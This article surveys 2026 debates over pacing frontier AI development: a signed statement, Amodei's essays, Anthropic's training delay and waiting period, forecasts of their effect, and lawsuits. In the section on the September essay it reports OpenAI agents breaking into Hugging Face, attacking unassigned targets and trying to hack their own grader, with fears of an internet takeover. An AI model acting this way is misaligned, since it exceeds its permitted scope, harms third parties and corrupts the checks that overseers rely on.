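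None of the 70 flatly rejected a pause. Grace Atwood of Anthropic came closest, writing that slowing down should mean moving more effort into safety rather than doing less research and development. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, did not want the United States to slow down while its competitors carried on. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines complained that many pause proposals would put control of AI into a few hands. Vie McCoy of OpenAI wrote in a separate post about signing that "I'm not in favor of stopping". McCoy hoped for a galaxy full of superintelligences and promised to fight any permanent pause.

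The other 40 or so commenters worried about the race, or asked for regulation or international cooperation, without making clear when AI should slow down. Some comments fit more than one group. Will Yager of Anthropic, for example, thought the world should "take the time to do this right", which could mean now or later. Only 6 per cent of signatories commented, and they may have had stronger opinions than the rest. But among those who gave a view on timing, about twice as many wanted the option to slow down as wanted to slow down immediately.

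The statement came out about a week after the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Only one of the 70 commenters, Walker Smith of Meta, mentioned the break-in. Many more wrote about how quickly AI was improving. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that models were doing more of the team's work every month and had significantly sped up its progress.

The break-in changed some people's minds. Mowshowitz had thought it was too early to force companies to slow down, but afterwards thought OpenAI in particular might have to halt to fix severe alignment problems. According to Mowshowitz, Altman said on a podcast that OpenAI had already done this, at least in part.

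### Why tools were easier to support than a halt

Gao and McCoy would probably disagree about whether governments should slow AI this year, but both could agree that governments should be able to. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had made this agreement easier by separating preparation from action and by using the word "pacing" instead of "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown". The organisers also avoided saying how bad the worst outcomes might be, so people could sign without believing that AI might kill everyone.

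Some people who had refused to support a ban could therefore sign without changing their minds. Ball had objected in 2025 that the proposed ban had no acceptable means of enforcement. He now said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. Nanda said having the option was "obviously good".

The request also required little of the signatories' employers. It did not require OpenAI or Anthropic to stop training anything, and both companies endorsed the statement. OpenAI said only that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Employees who feared that calling for a ban would damage their careers had much less to fear from signing a statement their company supported. The signatures are therefore weaker evidence of courage than the same number on a call for a ban would be. Still,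 nearly a quarter of the signatories signed anonymously. Some may have been worried about colleagues or managers, and others about strangers online.

Pause advocates have good reasons to want the same tools. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, would require governments to find computer clusters and inspect training runs, which they can't yet do well. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project became more optimistic after the statement came out. The forecaster Peter Wildeford thought it read almost like "a call for help". But he also said he didn't think anyone wanted to stop AI now, although PauseAI and others do.

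Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, was less impressed, calling the statement "decent by the standards of 2024" but too soft. He went through it clause by clause. The signatories began by writing that AI could create a dramatically better future, but that this was not guaranteed. Soares thought this was a strange way to describe experts' disagreement over whether AI has a 2–20 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of destroying civilisation. He wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, it would be closed immediately, and a joint statement that opened by praising the better commutes would look bad.

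He liked the warning that AI might outpace human control and the admission that society might need to buy time. But he disliked the vague phrase "emerging risks", because he suspected that readers would think of AI agents hacking a company, while many signatories were thinking of machines that replace humanity. He also objected to "security measures", because he believed that none would contain a self-improving superintelligence and that the phrase made the problem sound manageable.

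Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and right. As Soares fears, a politician could fund a study of pacing tools and believe the problem was being dealt with. But if the organisers had written the statement Soares wanted, they would have lost people like Hadfield, and probably OpenAI's endorsement as well.

### Amodei's essay in September

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei went further than the July statement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he said that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, not just prepare to do so. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had told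 them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. The break-in did little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would let a team of outside evaluators work inside it, with roughly the access its own employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI could progress without checks. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step at once. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, the outside evaluators there can publish their findings without the company editing them. The other two steps depend on other companies and on governments.

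Amodei also said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because he thought the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about aligning dangerous systems. He compared alignment research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

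This argument partly supports a pause. Pause advocates have long said that researchers need more time, and Amodei now agrees that researchers would know how to use it. A pause advocate could reply that now is therefore the best time to stop. Amodei might answer that researchers will learn more from the next models, but he could say the same about every new generation, and the next models may be more dangerous to study.

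Other company leaders supported his call within days. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported two days later that the heads of some of the largest AI companies had joined it. They included Altman and Musk, who had responded favourably, as Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had supported the ability to slow down before that, according to Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher who said so when signing the July statement. A favourable response did not commit the leaders to slowing down, though, and they could approve of pacing in general while disagreeing about which company should slow down and by how much.

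Politicians and campaigners wanted more than Amodei had proposed. Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026) reported that lawmakers had responded to the essay by calling for liability laws and a ban on superintelligence. Among campaigners, David Krueger thought that slowing down would not be enough, and PauseAI's treaty and ControlAI's worldwide prohibition would both go much further than Amodei's proposals.

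### What Anthropic did in November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law with five parts. Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model and report serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. The law would limit how quickly companies could use AI to improve AI, and would block models that passed certain capability thresholds without better safety and security.

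He also listed what Anthropic had already done voluntarily. Besides the six-week delay to pretraining, the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better systems for detecting misuse (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). It had moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior people. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

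The most unusual measure was a waiting period. After Anthropic finishes training any model that goes beyond the existing frontier, it will now wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a government agency extend it substantially.

Such a wait could slow AI development. Suppose a company finishes a much better model every 90 days and immediately uses each one to help build the next. With a 60-day wait, it would have to use the older model for two-thirds of each cycle. If AI later helped it finish a model every 30 days, the same wait would always keep its research two models behind, so the rule would restrict the company more as progress sped up. A 14-day wait would do much less, since the company would use the older model for only about a sixth of a 90-day cycle.

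The wait matters because Anthropic's models already help so much with its research. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI was much of the reason. Constantin adds that Anthropic had recently said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

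Some readers wondered whether the delay to training was real. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one person asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway, in which case calling the pause a safety measure would be safety-washing. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose this. Another pointed out that Anthropic was making other sacrifices, and moving over 100 skilled people away from capabilities work does seem harder to explain as part of a normal schedule. The embedded evaluators should be able to check, if they have the access that Amodei promised.

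### How much time the measures would buy

The day after the sequel appeared, the AI Futures Project published estimates of how much Amodei's measures would delay dangerous AI. In Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the group called the essay a step in the right direction but thought it did not go far enough. These are its median estimates for the waiting periods:

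| Waiting period | Delay to the full automation of AI research | Delay to the automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Lifland says all these numbers are very uncertain. They come from the group's own model of AI progress, so someone who expects automated research to matter less should expect a waiting period to matter less too.

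The six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect would be so small because Anthropic will keep doing research during the delay and can use what it learns when the training run starts in January.

Amodei called the same delay "very substantial", since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because six weeks may be a big sacrifice for a company in a close race but give the world very little extra time if the company's research continues and its rivals carry on.

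The AI Futures Project supports several of Amodei's proposals, including mandatory testing and embedded evaluators, but it wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible. It argues that a pause would give more time and show China that the United States was serious, while American diplomats tried very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the project thinks the United States should resume development, but as slowly as it could without falling behind. Many pause advocates would probably object to resuming before anyone has shown that development is safe.

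Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about how to slow down. Amodei would block models that reach a dangerous level without adequate safeguards. The AI Futures Project would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, at least for now. Lifland thinks officials would have to make disputed judgement calls about whether a model was safe enough under Amodei's approach, because the science of measuring risk is too immature. Anthropic's experience with ambiguous tests of biological knowledge supports this. Officials could measure computing power more easily, but a cap might also restrict harmless research.

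### Who should set the pace?

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, objected to Amodei's September plan for a different reason. He thought Amodei sincerely feared AI but should not be trusted to design the rules, because every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic. The company already did much of the testing it wanted governments to require of its competitors. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion. It announced the training delay 11 days later.

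Karpf was particularly doubtful about the evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf pointed out that banks admit supervisors because governments require it. He asked who would pay the evaluators at Anthropic, where he often saw even junior jobs advertised at about $400,000 a year. He argued that evaluators paid that much by the AI industry would depend on it for their income, while evaluators earning a fifth as much would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compared this to the energy company Enron and its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop Enron's fraud.

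This seems to be Karpf's best objection, and the right to publish without Anthropic's approval only partly addresses it, because an evaluator who is free to write anything may still not want to annoy a future employer. Karpf was less fair in saying that Amodei wanted the industry to regulate itself. The September essay had already called on governments to make other companies accept evaluators, and the November essay went further, proposing that the government license testers and that officials be able to block a model's release or even its training.

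Amodei also opposed two provisions that would have made a federal law more convenient for AI companies. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he wanted the law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. He also said that companies that obey the law should still be liable if they cause harm by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, strongly agreed on both points. These positions are hard to explain if Amodei's only aim was to protect Anthropic from regulation, though they don't prove that his other proposals are disinterested.

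Governments have begun to take up some of these ideas, mostly through voluntary promises so far. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September, recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators, according to Amodei. He also praised the White House for arranging a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

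### Sued for slowing down, and for carrying on

Competition law makes it risky for companies to agree among themselves to slow down. If rival manufacturers agree to release new products more slowly, customers may have to wait longer for better ones, and courts may treat the agreement as a conspiracy. Several people who signed the July statement mentioned this risk. Geoff Penington of OpenAI expected a coordinated slowdown to raise "a host of eg antitrust issues", and Amodei wrote in September that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

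On 18 September, six days after his essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers accused the companies' leaders of making an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that compancould discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Several executives can publicly favour a slowdown without having agreed to one, but a company's lawyers may still advise its leaders to say less.

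Two months later, on 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits brought the opposite complaint against the same four companies and Meta, asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the nonprofits relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and cited company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

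Together, the two lawsuits give executives reasons to avoid talking about either the danger or the remedy. This could harm pause advocates, who depend on executives' statements about both to persuade politicians. It also strengthens their argument that governments should set the rules, because companies would not have to agree on how fast to go if a law required all of them to slow down.

### What still separates the sides

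Amodei's proposed law contains what many people would call a pause. If officials could stop the training of any model that passed a dangerous capability threshold without adequate safeguards, that would be a conditional pause, and it would be legally binding, unlike Anthropic's own policy. But he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely.

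The disagreement about safety is mainly over how much time is needed. Amodei thinks one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project thinks reducing it to a very low level would take many years, even with AI systems helping with the safety research. Amodei also says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so even a delay of one or two years would use up the whole lead unless the United States extended it or China slowed down too. He supports stricter controls on chip exports to extend the lead. Lifland thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary, and complains that Amodei hardly mentions international coordination in the sequel.

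Someone at Anthropic might want everyone to slow down but refuse to stop alone because they fear what rivals would do. A commenter in the discussion of the training delay illustrated this with rough numbers. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that things go well if Anthropic develops advanced AI quickly, and a 60 per cent chance if someone less careful does. If Anthropic stopped and its rivals didn't, the chance would fall to 60 per cent. A slowdown that included the rivals might be better than either. This is an argument against a unilateral pause, but not against the treaty that PauseAI wants, which would stop the rivals too. To reject the treaty, Amodei has to rely on his belief that a global halt is infeasible, or that the lost benefits would outweigh the gain in safety.

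He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Under that promise, the company itself decides whether the evidence is bad enough to stop. PauseAI would make developers stop first and continue only after showing that their systems were safe.
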